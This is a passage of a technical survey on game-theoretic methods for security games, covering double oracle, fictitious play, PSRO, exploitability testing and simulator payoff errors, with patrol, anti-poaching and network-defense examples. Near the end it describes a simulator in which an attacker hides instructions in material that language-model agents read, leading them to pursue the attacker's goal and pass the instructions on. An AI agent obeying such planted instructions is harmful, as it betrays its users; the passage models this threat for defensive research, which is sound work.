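In round 3, the guard stands at target 1 with probability p and at target 2 otherwise, conceding 3(1 − p) to an attack on target 1 and 2p to an attack on target 2. These are equal at p = 0.6, where both attacks earn 1.2. An attack on target 3 would earn only 1, and a guard at target 3 would concede 2.4 on average, compared with 1.2 at target 1 or 2. Neither side gains by using target 3, so the method stops without listing it.

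Fictitious play also never selects target 3 in this game, but it takes longer to find the right proportions for the other two. If both sides start at target 1, move simultaneously and break ties in favor of target 1, the guard's average after ten rounds happens to match its equilibrium strategy, (0.6, 0.4). The attacker's average is also (0.6, 0.4), but its equilibrium strategy is (0.4, 0.6), so exploitability is still 0.4.

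Exploitability can rise from one round of double oracle to the next. If target 3 were worth 1.5, the first three rounds would have the same restricted equilibria, with an exploitability of 0.3 in the third. The method would then add attack 3. In round 4 the attacker would strike only target 3, because the defender's list has no guard for it. The defender's best response to that attack concedes nothing, so exploitability would jump to 1.5. Adding guard 3 would then solve the game, with a value of 4/3. Anyone who stops early should therefore keep the best bound found so far for each side, as with fictitious play.

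### Why it stops, and how long that can take

If both best responses in some round are already on the lists, the current mixes form an equilibrium of the full game. No listed strategy earns more than the player's current mix in the restricted equilibrium, so neither best response does. Each best response earns at least as much as any other strategy in the full game, so no strategy can improve on the current mixes.

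Every earlier round must therefore add at least one strategy, and a finite game has only finitely many to add. As *CAP-DO* (2026) notes, the number of additions can't exceed the number of strategies missing from the starting lists. If the defender has m strategies, the attacker has n, and each list starts with one, the limit is m + n − 2. The three-target game allows four additions, and the run above made two. For ten guards and 100 targets, the limit is about 1.7 × 10¹³.

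McMahan and colleagues expected to stay far below the bound because many strategies are never worth considering, such as a route that takes the robot far out of its way, and their experiments supported this. The robot's oracle was Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, with a penalty for places that a sensor was likely to watch.

| Map grid | Possible sensor placements | Time for the full linear program | Time for double oracle | Rounds |
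|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 × 45 | 32 | 57 s | 1.9 s | 15 |
| 54 × 45 | 328 | 104 s | 8.4 s | 47 |
| 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713 s | 18.3 s | 30 |

The full program was running short of memory on the largest map, which exaggerates the last comparison. The method is fast when an equilibrium needs few strategies. In one solution, the opponent put 99% of the probability on four sensor placements.

Some equilibria use nearly all of the pure strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium uses all three moves. If one guard protects n targets of equal worth, both sides must mix over all n targets. But in the guard game, a few targets are enough for a good approximation. Once both lists hold the same t targets, each worth 1, the guard covers each with probability 1/t, and an attacker who switches to an unlisted target gains only 1/t. With ten targets on each list, the exploitability is 0.1, even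 if the game has a million targets.

In *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2024) constructed games in which double oracle takes exponentially long even to approximate an equilibrium. In one, each player picks a number from 0 to n − 1. The higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one, and the loser loses the same amount. The only equilibrium is for both players to pick the highest number. If both lists start with only 0, the best reply is 1, because it wins 2 points and any higher number wins only 1. The best reply to 1 is then 2, and so on, so each round adds only one number to each list. Until the lists reach n − 1, each player could still gain 2 points by switching.

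If the players choose their numbers by writing k binary digits one at a time, without seeing each other's digits, each player has 2ᵏ strategies, but the length of the game's description grows only in proportion to k. With 20 digits, double oracle needs about a million rounds when it starts from the lowest number, and starting from random numbers saves only a constant factor on average. Tie-breaking rules don't help, because every restricted equilibrium and best response is unique. Fictitious play would climb in the same way, because the best reply to an even mix of the numbers from 0 to m is m + 1.

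Zhang and Sandholm also found games in which the method is slow even though both players see everything that has happened, but only if it breaks ties badly. In the most restricted of these games, where each sequence of moves leads to its own position, the slow run depends on adding replies that do not raise the player's payoff. Adding only replies that gain at least some minimum amount prevents that slow run. Whether this rule guarantees fast convergence in general is still open.

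For games with many moves, the sequence-form and extensive-form variants of double oracle are guaranteed to finish in a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the game. Both let a player switch between stored plans at each decision point, instead of choosing one plan at the start. Even plain double oracle usually needs only tens or hundreds of rounds to produce strong strategies in very large games, according to Zhang and Sandholm.

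### One loop with different weights

Double oracle and fictitious play both reply to a mix of stored strategies, but they choose the weights differently. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses this shared structure to fit both methods, and simpler kinds of self-play, into one loop called policy-space response oracles (PSRO).

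PSRO stores policies, which are complete strategies for games with many moves, usually neural networks. In each round, it simulates the stored policies against each other to estimate their payoffs and computes a weight for each policy. It then uses reinforcement learning to train a new policy for each side against the opponent's weighted mix, and adds the new policies to the stored ones.

The table shows what the choice of weights does in the game with targets worth 3, 2 and 1, when the defender has stored a guard at target 1 and then a guard at target 2:

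| Weights on the stored strategies | Method | Chance of a guard at targets 1 and 2 | Best attack earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the newest | Iterated best response, or Cournot adjustment | 0 and 1 | 3 |
| Equal | Fictitious play | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Equilibrium of the restricted game | Double oracle | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.2 |

Plain self-play between two learning programs also fits the loop, with all the weight on the opponent's policy that is still in training.

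Fictitious play can reach weights of 0.6 and 0.4 only by storing repeated policies, for example three copies of "guard target 1" and two of "guard target 2". Double oracle finds these weights from one copy of each, but it needs a table of payoffs, which fictitious play does not. With 50 policies on each side, the table has 2,500 entries. When each entry takes many simulator runs, the computation needed to fill the table grows quadratically with the number of policies, as Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026) point out in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*.

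Lanctot and colleagues saw a weakness in both ways of weighting the stored policies. Fictitious play ignores how well the policies do when it sets their weights, so it improves only by producing the same replies repeatedly. A reply to the equilibrium of a restricted game can do poorly in situations that the equilibrium never reaches. As a compromise, they give every stored policy some minimum weight, so that a new policy trains against all of them.

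A rule that sets weights using only the payoffs between stored strategies cannot avoid the worst case. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, proved that for any such rule and any N, there is a game with N strategies a side in which PSRO either never finds the strategies needed to solve the game or takes at least N − 1 rounds. The theorem covers both equal weights and restricted equilibria. Some of these games have an equilibrium with only S strategies, and a rule that uses the full game's payoffs could solve them in S + 2 rounds. With N = 100 and S = 3, that is five rounds instead of at least 99.

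Global PSRO, a method by Zhang and colleagues, trains replies to several different mixes in each round. Because the full payoffs of a large game are unavailable, it estimates how exploitable the best mix would be if each reply were added to the list, then keeps the reply with the lowest estimate. In their experiments, it came closer to equilibrium than other versions of PSRO with the same amount of simulated play.

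### Checkpoints and poachers

Road networks suit double oracle because both sides have too many strategies to list. The attacker chooses a route to a target, and the defender chooses which roads get checkpoints. In 2011 Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues applied the method to police checkpoints in Mumbai. Xue and colleagues cite that work for an estimate of 6.6 × 10¹⁸ possible attack paths. A network with only 20 junctions has that many paths if a road joins every pair. Double oracle stores only the routes and checkpoint plans that best responses have produced.

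This advantage disappears in the pursuit games of Xue and colleagues. The exact method that ran out of memory on these games also grew a restricted game, but that restricted game had to include an ending for every escape route.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Security Games with Real-Time Information* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2018) shows, for anti-poaching patrols, that using deep reinforcement learning as the oracle avoids listing routes. In the paper's zero-sum game, a ranger and a poacher move around a grid. The poacher enters at a random point with a limited number of snares. The ranger gains by removing snares and catching the poacher, and loses whenever a snare catches an animal. Both leave footprints, and each sees only the other's footprints in their current cell.

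Each pure strategy is a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of every move and picks the move with the highest estimate. The ranger's network takes in the map as 19 layers of numbers. Eight show the poacher's footprints entering or leaving each cell the ranger has seen, in four directions, and eight show the ranger's own. The other three show the ranger's position, the chance that a snare in each cell succeeds, and the time.

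Plain PSRO did poorly on this game. Each reply takes so long to train that only a few rounds are possible, and Wang and colleagues give three reasons why those rounds are wasted:

- The first networks start with random settings, so the early replies only learn to beat nonsense.
- Later replies fit one particular restricted equilibrium too closely.
- One ranger network has to learn to deal with poachers from every entry point.

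Their algorithm, DeDOL, changes how the loop starts. The first poacher walks at random, favoring directions where snares are more likely to succeed and taking footprints into account, and the first ranger sweeps the area at random. DeDOL also splits the game into local versions with one entry point each, trains them in parallel and pools the resulting strategies. In small games, it did about as well as counterfactual regret minimization, a standard no-regret method for games with many moves. That method has to go through the whole game in every round, and it ran out of memory on large maps. There, DeDOL's patrols did much better than the simpler strategies Wang and colleagues tried. A later study of the same game, *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Security Games with Real-Time Information* (2022), describes its own training procedure as simpler and faster than DeDOL's.

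### Stealthy takeovers

FlipIt models break-ins that go unnoticed. An attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a password or a server, and neither learns who controls it without acting. *PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) turns FlipIt into a training environment. In each of 100 steps, a player can do nothing, check the resource and lose 1 point, or take it over and lose 2 points. Holding the resource earns 1 point a step.

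The Flip-PSRO method keeps only part of the PSRO loop. In the main tests, the attackers form a fixed pool of five scripted types, such as one that strikes every four steps and one that strikes in bursts. The defender trains against a mix of the five, weighted by probabilities computed from its results against each one. The weighting is meant to give the defender more practice against the hardest attackers. The method doesn't solve for an equilibrium at any step, partly because the game isn't zero-sum.

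| Defender | Average reward against the five attackers |
|---|---|
| A separate specialist trained for each attacker | 40.0 |
| Flip-PSRO, counting a game as won if the defender holds the resource over half the time | 31.1 |
| Flip-PSRO, equal weights | 25.8 |
| Iterated best response, training on one attacker after another | 23.2 |
| Best scripted defender | 13.8 |

The defender trained by iterated best response got worse against its early opponents. It scored 23.5 against the last attacker it trained on, close to the specialist's 23.7. Against the burst attacker, the second it trained on, it scored only 9.2, compared with the specialist's 42.0.

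Against seven versions of the attackers with different timings, which no defender had trained against, Flip-PSRO averaged about 32 and iterated best response about 14. These versions still belong to the same scripted families. The averages show that a defender handles a range of known behavior, but they don't measure exploitability, and an attacker trained against the finished defender could do much better. The tests also cover only one resource, whereas a real network has many.

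### Networks of thousands of devices

On a large network, each side must also choose which device to act on and what to do there. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2026) addresses this problem with MetaDOAR, which runs double oracle with learned best responses in a simulator modeled on the Volt Typhoon intrusions. MetaDOAR adds a filter to an earlier version, DOAR, so that it considers only a few devices before each action instead of all of them.

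The filter gives each device a list of numbers based on its identity code, its number of connections, whether the player can see it and whether the attacker controls it. A small neural network turns these numbers into a vector zᵢ, and another turns the player's view of the whole network into a vector h. The score of device i is zᵢ · h + b, where b is a learned constant. The number of devices that pass grows with the logarithm of the network's size. At the standard setting, three pass in a network of 1,000 devices and four in a network of 10,000.

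To train the filter, the program adjusts the scores to reduce the difference between the average score of the chosen devices and the reward that followed. Devices chosen when rewards are high gradually get higher scores. The rule can also raise the score of a device that was chosen by chance just before something good happened elsewhere. Lanier and Vorobeychik describe it as a heuristic.

MetaDOAR also saves computation by caching the estimates of its critic, a neural network that predicts the future reward of each possible action on a chosen device. It reuses an estimate when the computer network's state is the same after rounding. It deletes an estimate when the device or one of its direct neighbors changes, or after 50 steps. It also empties the whole cache every 200 steps, and it recalculates a random 1% of the estimates it would otherwise reuse.

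A theorem bounds the loss the filter can cause. Let Δ be the largest gap, in any situation, between the value of the best action overall and the value of the best action left after the filter removes devices. Against a fixed opponent mix, the filtered reply is then at most Δ/(1 − γ) worse than a true best response, where the discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight. The experiments use γ = 0.99, so a filter that loses up to 0.01 at each decision could lose up to 1 in total.

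This guarantee assumes that the player always picks the truly best action among those left, that the player's observations reveal the state of the network, and that reused estimates cause no errors. It does not bound Δ, which would be large if the filter dropped the one device that mattered.

| Devices | DOAR | Best other method | MetaDOAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.9 ± 24.9 | 50.0 ± 25.0 | 51.5 ± 23.5 |
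| 100 | 1.00 ± 0.25 | 0.96 ± 0.21 | 1.50 ± 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 ± 0.02 | 0.07 ± 0.02 | 0.14 ± 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 ± 0.001 | 0.007 ± 0.001 | 0.010 ± 0.002 |

The table is weak evidence of a stronger defense. It gives the average payoff per device at the computed equilibrium, from only two runs of each method. Lanier and Vorobeychik describe the game as zero-sum, which would make the two players' payoffs average zero. But the averages are positive, and Lanier and colleagues describe the underlying simulator as general-sum. A higher average then means that the players do better in total, which could be due to the attacker's gains as much as the defender's. Exploitability would be a better measure, but the table doesn't include it.

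Networks of 20,000 devices appear only in tests of speed and memory. Several rival methods ran out of memory at that size, while MetaDOAR was about as fast as DOAR. The number of devices the filter lets through hardly affects payoffs. With 1,000 devices, the average payoff was 139 when the filter let through three and 135 when it let through 150.

### When to average and when to grow

The choice between double oracle and fictitious play depends mainly on how long a best response takes to compute. Double oracle usually needs fewer best responses. In the robot experiments, computing them took at least 90% of the running time, so using fewer rounds cut the total time almost proportionally. Fewer rounds also help with air-marshal tours and road checkpoints, where each best response may require solving an integer program. When a best response takes a fraction of a millisecond, as it does when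 the defender only has to sort 100 targets, fictitious play can run for a million rounds and never needs a linear program.

Double oracle does best when some equilibrium uses few strategies and the payoffs are exact. Fictitious play is the safer choice when simulating payoffs takes a lot of computation, or when an equilibrium uses so many strategies that the restricted game becomes large.

When PSRO has to learn its replies in limited training time, it often completes too few rounds, which may explain its poor results in the comparison by Rudolph and colleagues. Neural fictitious self-play keeps improving the same two networks, whereas PSRO usually trains a new one for each reply. DeDOL's starting strategies and local versions reduce the training PSRO needs, but they require knowledge of the particular game.

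A program can also average while it grows the game. Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026) point out in *Virtual Double Oracle* that programs for large games rarely solve the restricted game exactly anyway. An earlier method, Online Double Oracle, runs multiplicative weights on the current lists and outputs the average. Whenever it adds a strategy, it resets all the weights to equal values, discarding what it has learned.

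Virtual Double Oracle gives a new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been on the list from the start. This takes one calculation because a strategy's total payoff over τ past rounds is τ times its payoff against the opponent's average strategy over those rounds, as with the running totals in fictitious play. For example, if two listed strategies have weights 2 and 1 and the new one would have earned a weight of 3, the player uses them with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. Resetting the weights would give each strategy a probability of 1/3.

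If the lists grow to k strategies over T rounds, exploitability is of order √(k ln k / T) with resets and √(k/T) without. For 100 strategies and 10,000 rounds, these are about 0.21 and 0.1, ignoring constants. The second rate requires that the total penalty for adding strategies grow no faster than k. Experiments support this condition, but it is unproven. The second rate also measures exploitability only against strategies already on the lists, so a final call to each oracle is still needed to check for better replies outside them.

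Hammar and Stadler's program averages its threshold strategies with equal weights. It could instead choose the weights by solving the restricted game, which might need fewer replies, but after 100 rounds it would have to estimate 10,000 payoffs by simulation.

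## How approximate solutions are measured and where they go wrong

A computed defense can fall short of equilibrium for four reasons, which can occur together. The program may stop after too few rounds, its oracles may return replies that are not quite the best, its payoffs may be estimated from a limited number of simulator runs, and its model may not match the real system.

| Source of error | Example | What reveals it |
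|---|---|---|
| Too few rounds | The upper and lower bounds on the value are still far apart | Exact best responses to the current averages |
| Inexact best responses | A learned attacker never discovers a weak target | A stronger or different learner |
| Estimated payoffs | Each payoff is the average of four noisy simulator runs | More runs |
| Wrong model | A target is worth more than the defender assumed | Tests outside the model |

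With exact oracles and known payoffs, only the first and last errors can occur, and exploitability measures the first exactly. However, papers calculate exploitability differently. After the ten simultaneous rounds in the two-target game, the attacker could gain 0.12 by switching and the defender could save 0.18, so the exploitability is the total, 0.3. Rudolph and colleagues halve the total to get 0.15, while Lanier and colleagues take the larger gain, 0.18.

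Running more rounds does not always remove the first error quickly. Lanier and colleagues used fictitious play to solve games with 21 strategies per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. The remaining error averaged 0.002 when each player mixed two strategies at equilibrium and 0.008 when each mixed twelve. Increasing the number of rounds from 400 to 20,000 did not eliminate this error.

### Replies that are only nearly best

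An ε-best response is a strategy whose payoff is at most ε below the best possible. *Approximating Auction Equilibria with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two versions of fictitious play that use such replies. Van der Genugten introduced weakened fictitious play in 2000, and Leslie and Collins extended it in 2006 to allow errors in the averaging step as well. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2024) lists the conditions under which the extended version converges wherever ordinary fictitious play does:

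- The reply error in round t, εₜ, shrinks to zero.
- The step size shrinks to zero, but the sum of all the steps is infinite.
- The averaging errors cancel out over long stretches of play.

An error of 1/t in round t meets the first condition, but a constant error of 0.1 does not. The usual step size, 1/(t + 1), meets the second. A step of 1/(t + 1)² would shrink too fast, because the starting strategy would keep half the total weight forever. Random sampling errors usually meet the third condition, since they fall on both sides of the true average. A neural network that always overstates the guard's time at target 1 by 0.05 violates it, however long the program runs.

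*Robustness Properties in Fictitious-Play-Type Algorithms* (2016) proves a similar result for a wider class of methods and uses it to design algorithms that need less computation. A program can compute rough replies in the early rounds and more accurate ones later.

Much less is known about errors that stay. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) proves that if every reply is within d of the best, neither player can gain more than the following after T rounds:

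(T + 1)/(2T) + d/2

The permanent error adds only d/2, but the first term never falls below 1/2, which is half the payoff range if payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The proof does not assume a zero-sum game, so the bound must also hold for games such as Shapley's, where fictitious play never converges.

The guarantee is better when the attacker uses multiplicative weights and only the defender needs an oracle. With an exact oracle, the attacker's regret alone bounds the exploitability. If the oracle's reply concedes up to ε more than the best reply in every round, the defender's regret is at most ε a round, and the bound becomes:

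exploitability ≤ ε + (attacker's regret)/t

In the game with 100 targets, an oracle that is always off by up to 0.05 raises the error bound after 231 rounds from 0.1 to 0.15, because the oracle's error is added once and does not accumulate over the rounds.

### When double oracle finds no improvement

Double oracle stops when neither oracle can improve on the restricted equilibrium. With oracles accurate only to within ε, the same stopping rule gives an approximate equilibrium. Let v be the attacker's payoff in the restricted equilibrium. If the attacker's oracle finds nothing better than v, the best reply in the full game earns at most v + ε. If the defender's oracle finds nothing that concedes less than v, the best reply concedes at least v − ε. Neither side can gain more than ε by deviating, so the total exploitability is at most 2ε. *Online Double Oracle* (2021) proves this result and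 notes that the method still stops in finite games.

For example, in the third round of the earlier game with targets worth 3, 2 and 1.5, attacks on targets 1 and 2 earn 1.2, and an attack on target 3 would earn 1.5. An attacker's oracle with an error of 0.3 may return target 1 or 2, and the method then stops with an exploitability of 0.3.

The guarantee requires a known ε, which reinforcement learning does not provide. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) therefore calls the output of its double oracle method an "empirical equilibrium". The method stops when the value of the restricted game stops changing. The result is still provably an equilibrium if the final solution has zero captures and the estimated payoffs are accurate, because the attacker's oracle searches a finite list exactly and no defense can do better than zero captures.

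A steady value is, on its own, weak evidence of convergence. In Zhang and Sandholm's number-picking game, both players have the same list of strategies in every round, so the value of the restricted game is always 0. A program that stopped when the value settled would stop almost at once, while each player could still gain 2 points by switching strategies. Lanier and Vorobeychik report that the average payoff in their network game levels off after about three rounds, and take this as a sign of convergence.

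### Why a learned tester understates exploitability

To measure a strategy's exploitability in a large game, researchers usually freeze the strategy and train a new opponent against it. A best response would earn at least as much as this opponent, so the measured exploitability is a lower bound on the true value.

After the ten rounds in the two-target game, the guard stands at target 1 with probability 0.7. An attack on target 1 earns 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, and an attack on target 2 earns 0.7. The defender's exact best reply concedes 0.6, so the true exploitability is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. If the tester's attacker never tries target 1, it scores only 0.7, and the measured exploitability is 0.1. If the tester's defender also always guards target 2, it concedes 1.2, and the measured exploitability is −0.5. True exploitability cannot be negative, so a negative measurement proves that a tester has failed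 to find a best reply, but a small positive measurement does not prove that both testers have found one.

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measured how much exploitability a learned tester misses. Their tester combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and it can use the frozen opponent's strategy to work out which hidden cards are likely. In two small games, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, the neural version found between 86% and 97% of the true exploitability. They then tested it on three simple strategies whose exact exploitability is known, in two-player Texas hold'em restricted to four betting actions, which still leaves about 4.4 × 10¹³ decision points. The table compares their tester with local best response, an older method that uses a short search and a hand-written poker rule. The first column of numbers is in big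 blinds per game.

| Frozen strategy | True exploitability, both seats | Found by learned tester | Found by local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 69% | 99.1% |
| Random moves | 8.80 | 98.9% | 64.6% |

The two testers each miss about a third of the exploitability of one strategy, but the strategy is different for each tester. The higher of the two scores is never below 98.9%, so testers built in different ways can catch what the other misses. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), a study of games with thousands of players, uses this idea. It trains three opponents by three different methods, with 50,000 simulated games for training, and reports the score of the strongest.

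Other studies test strategies with a single learning method. For games too large for exact calculation, Yu and colleagues train a new PPO opponent for 10,000 updates against each frozen strategy. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trains a separate deep Q-network for each seat against frozen versions of Solly, a program that plays Liar's Poker. These opponents won about 1 point a round against a version of Solly with only 10,000 training steps and less against later versions. This trend is useful evidence of progress, but according to the paper, an optimal opponent might find better exploits.

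Timbers and colleagues suggest that the effort needed to find an exploit is also informative. A chess program that loses to one obscure line of play has the same exploitability as one that always resigns, but an opponent needs more training to beat the first. A defender could likewise record how many games a simulated attacker needs to find a gap in a patrol, although a real attacker might find it by other means.

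The lower bound applies to the tester's true average payoff, not to a score from a limited number of games. If the defender guards target 1 with probability 0.7, each attack there earns either 0 or 3, so the average of 1,000 attacks typically falls within about 0.09 of the true average, 0.9. Picking the best of several such scores introduces a bias. If a defender tests five equally good patrols this way and reports the one with the lowest score, that score averages about 0.85. Rudolph and colleagues avoid this bias by choosing each method's settings in one set of runs and reporting results from a second set with new random seeds. Xue and colleagues' main results instead use the best of five tests.

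### Reward curves from co-trained opponents

Many studies plot each side's reward while both are learning. These curves do not measure distance from equilibrium, because a player's reward can rise when it improves or when its opponent gets worse. Suppose that in the two-target game the attacker's network never discovers target 1. The guard settles at target 2 and both rewards settle at 0. The defender seems to have won, but an attack on target 1 would earn 3 every time. An exploitability test that also missed target 1 would wrongly report 0.

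Shahid, Ishum and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents*, trained an attacker and a defender on a simulated server with 10 to 15 ports, of which 3 to 7 were vulnerable. To break in, the attacker must send at least 300 requests to a vulnerable port. It can scan ports, cancel an attack or change its IP address, but changing the address resets the request count. The defender sees traffic statistics that mix attacks with ordinary use. It can limit traffic from an address or to a port, set traps, close a port or wait. The attacker gains 100 points for a successful break-in and loses 80 for hitting a trap. The game is zero-sum, and both sides learn with deep Q-networks.

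The defender's reward peaked near 60,000 within the first 200 games, while the attacker's fell to between −40,000 and −60,000. In longer training, the defender averaged about 30 to 40, and it reached 300 to 600 in a later stage with more complex strategies. In the standard setting, the attacker almost never won. Shahid and colleagues conclude that richer defenses "decisively tilt the equilibrium", but they did not compute exploitability or train a new attacker against the finished defender.

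Their own observations suggest that part of the result may be due to an undertrained attacker. When they raised the number of requests needed to 400, the attacker succeeded less often, but it also learned more slowly because it was rewarded less often. It is therefore unclear from the curves how much of the drop came from the harder target and how much from the slower learning. Training a new attacker for much longer against the frozen defender would help to separate the two effects. Mareddy plans such a test for the drone patrol that stopped 87% of attacks, which may also have faced an undertrained attacker.

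Matches between finished strategies are more informative than training curves, but they can still mislead. *Approximate Exploitability* reports results for a Leduc poker program trained with an ordinary policy-gradient method. A near-equilibrium opponent beat it by 0.72 a game on average, while an exact best response would have won 2.39. The near-equilibrium opponent won less because an equilibrium strategy is designed to limit its own losses, not to exploit the opponent's mistakes. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) adds that tests against a fixed set of opponents can favor programs that exploit those opponents' particular flaws but are easy to exploit themselves.

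### Payoffs from a simulator

When payoffs come from a simulator, the program solves a game that differs slightly from the true one. Let Dᵢⱼ be the defender's true payoff when row i meets column j, and D̂ᵢⱼ the estimate. Let τ be the largest error in any entry of either player's table. Suppose x and y form an equilibrium of the estimated game. For any row i that the defender might switch to:

(Dy)ᵢ ≤ (D̂y)ᵢ + τ ≤ xᵀD̂y + τ ≤ xᵀDy + 2τ

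Here (Dy)ᵢ is the average payoff of row i against y, and xᵀDy is the average payoff of x against y. The first step holds because no estimate is off by more than τ, and the second because x is a best response in the estimated game. The third adds another τ to return to the true payoffs. The defender can therefore gain at most 2τ by switching strategies, and the same argument applies to the attacker. Lanier and colleagues credit this bound to Tuyls and colleagues. The bound also holds in games that are not zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, the total exploitability is also at most 2τ, because the payoff of x against y cancels when the two players' gains are added.

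For example, suppose a simulator estimates the value of target 1 as 3.3 instead of 3 and the value of target 2 as 0.9 instead of 1, so that τ = 0.3. In the estimated equilibrium, the defender guards target 1 with probability 0.79 instead of 0.75. The exploitability of this equilibrium in the true game is 0.14, well below the bound of 0.6.

Error in the estimated payoffs adds to the other errors. If the restricted equilibrium is exact for the estimated payoffs, and an oracle accurate to within ε finds no better reply under those estimates, each player can gain at most 2τ + ε by changing strategy, where τ is the maximum error in the estimated payoffs.

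### Errors that cannot matter

A single bad estimate makes τ large even if no player would ever use the strategies involved. Lanier and colleagues (2026) therefore weight each error by the probability that the opponent plays that column:

τ_D(y) = maxᵢ Σⱼ yⱼ |D̂ᵢⱼ − Dᵢⱼ|

The defender gains at most 2τ_D(y) by switching. The proof is the same as before, except that the error in a row's average payoff is now an average of the errors in that row weighted by y, so columns that the attacker never plays have weight zero. The attacker's bound weights errors by x in the same way.

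A still sharper bound uses the direction of each error. A player can gain by deviating only if the estimates understate the payoff of a strategy it could switch to or overstate the payoff of its equilibrium strategy. Suppose the two-target game has a third target that is worth 0.9, but the simulator estimates 0.5. The defender leaves it open, so the attacker can earn 0.9 there instead of 0.75. If the third target is worth 0.5 and the simulator estimates 0.7, the defender is still right to leave it open. The general bound, 2τ, is 0.8 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. For the attacker's gain, the sharper bound is 0.4 and 0, and the true gains are 0.15 and 0.

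The weighting also shows which payoffs a program needs to simulate. If the defender has m strategies and uses s of them in equilibrium, and the attacker has n and uses r, the payoffs that can affect either player's gain number:

mr + ns − sr

The program needs to simulate only the payoffs in which at least one side plays a strategy from its final mix. With 21 strategies a side, that is 80 of the 441 payoffs if each final mix contains two strategies, and 360 if each contains twelve. The program can guess the rest, and however bad the guesses are, they cannot make the resulting strategies more exploitable than the errors in the simulated payoffs allow.

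### Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling

In PSRO, which grows a small game by adding trained policies, simulating the payoffs between stored policies can take most of the time. Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling (RWPS), the method that Lanier and colleagues propose, simulates a few payoffs in each round and predicts the others:

1. The program describes each policy by a short list of numbers, such as the average and spread of its actions in 32 test situations.
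2. It trains three small neural networks to predict payoffs from these descriptions, using every payoff simulated so far. Where the networks disagree, the prediction is uncertain.
3. It solves 32 randomly varied versions of the estimated game and averages the equilibrium strategies. It then mixes in some equal weighting, so that every policy keeps a chance of being tested.
4. It scores each missing payoff by multiplying the two policies' average weights by the uncertainty of the prediction.
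5. It simulates the payoff with the highest score, except that 15% of the time it picks one at random.
6. It solves the completed table and carries all simulated payoffs into the next round.

The random picks protect against policies that look alike but behave differently. Two attackers may act identically in all 32 test situations but differ elsewhere, so that one is harmless and the other dangerous. Lanier and colleagues prove that any fixed rule based only on the descriptions and past payoffs can miss the dangerous one.

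They first compared RWPS with other methods on artificial games with known payoffs. In the first game below, the equilibrium uses two strategies a side. The second is a version of Colonel Blotto, in which each player divides five soldiers among three fields, and its equilibrium uses twelve. Minimum-regret-first search explores around the pair of strategies with the smallest known gain from switching. Information-gain search chooses the payoff expected to reveal most about which pair that is. Progressive sampling drops a pair once its payoff clearly cannot matter. The table gives exploitability after twelve rounds, averaged over 16 random seeds:

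| Method | Two-strategy equilibrium | Colonel Blotto | Simulator runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWPS | 0.024 | 0.082 | 256 |
| Minimum-regret-first search | 0.091 | 0.222 | 256 |
| Information-gain search | 0.113 | 0.276 | 256 |
| Random choice | 0.113 | 0.293 | 256 |
| Progressive sampling | 0.223 | 0.627 | 256 |
| Simulating every payoff | 0.036 | 0.045 | 784 |

On the first game, RWPS did about as well as simulating every payoff, with a third of the runs. It did worse on Blotto, where most payoffs matter. Progressive sampling needs far more runs than this budget allows, so it never dropped a pair. About 62% of the gain over random choice came from the predictions and 38% from the scoring rule.

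Lanier and colleagues then used two cyber-defense simulators. In CyGym, an attacker takes over devices on a network that the defender can only partly observe. The Agentic Network Security Game replaces the devices with AI agents built on large language models. The attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent pursues the attacker's goal, often while still finishing its normal task. Compromised agents can pass the instructions on to other agents. The defender can audit, re-instruct, reset or isolate an agent, and the attacker cannot see resets.

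Each test started with a mostly simulated payoff table, with 11 payoffs missing in CyGym and 13 in the agent game. In both, RWPS had to simulate only one more payoff to reach the lowest exploitability any method achieved. Random choice without predictions and minimum-regret-first search had to simulate most of the missing payoffs to reach that level. A version of RWPS that kept the predictions but chose which payoffs to simulate at random needed four in the agent game. In CyGym it did almost as well as the full method, so the predictions accounted for most of the advantage there.

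These tests measure exploitability only against the six or seven stored policies on each side. They show that RWPS solves the small payoff table well with few runs, but a newly trained attacker could still beat the resulting defense. RWPS also lost its advantage on a third simulator, Cyberwheel, where every method that simulated additional payoffs did about equally well and random variation between runs was larger than the differences between policies.

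### What a guarantee takes

The sharper bounds were four to six times tighter than 2τ in tests on artificial games, but computing them requires the true payoffs, which a defender does not have. Lanier and colleagues also derive a bound that can be computed without the true payoffs. It uses the highest possible payoff wherever a switch would lead to an unsimulated entry and adds a margin for random variation in the simulated ones.

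With four simulator runs per payoff, this bound was about 0.94 on the two games with two-strategy equilibria, where the worst possible value is 1. The true exploitability was 0.017 and 0.038. If the program simulates only the 80 payoffs that matter, lowering the bound to 0.25 takes about 16 runs each, or 1,280 in total. Lowering it to 0.05 takes 408 runs each, or 32,640 in total. Simulating all 441 payoffs four times each takes 1,764 runs, so a good strategy can take far fewer runs to find than to certify.

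### When the model does not match the system

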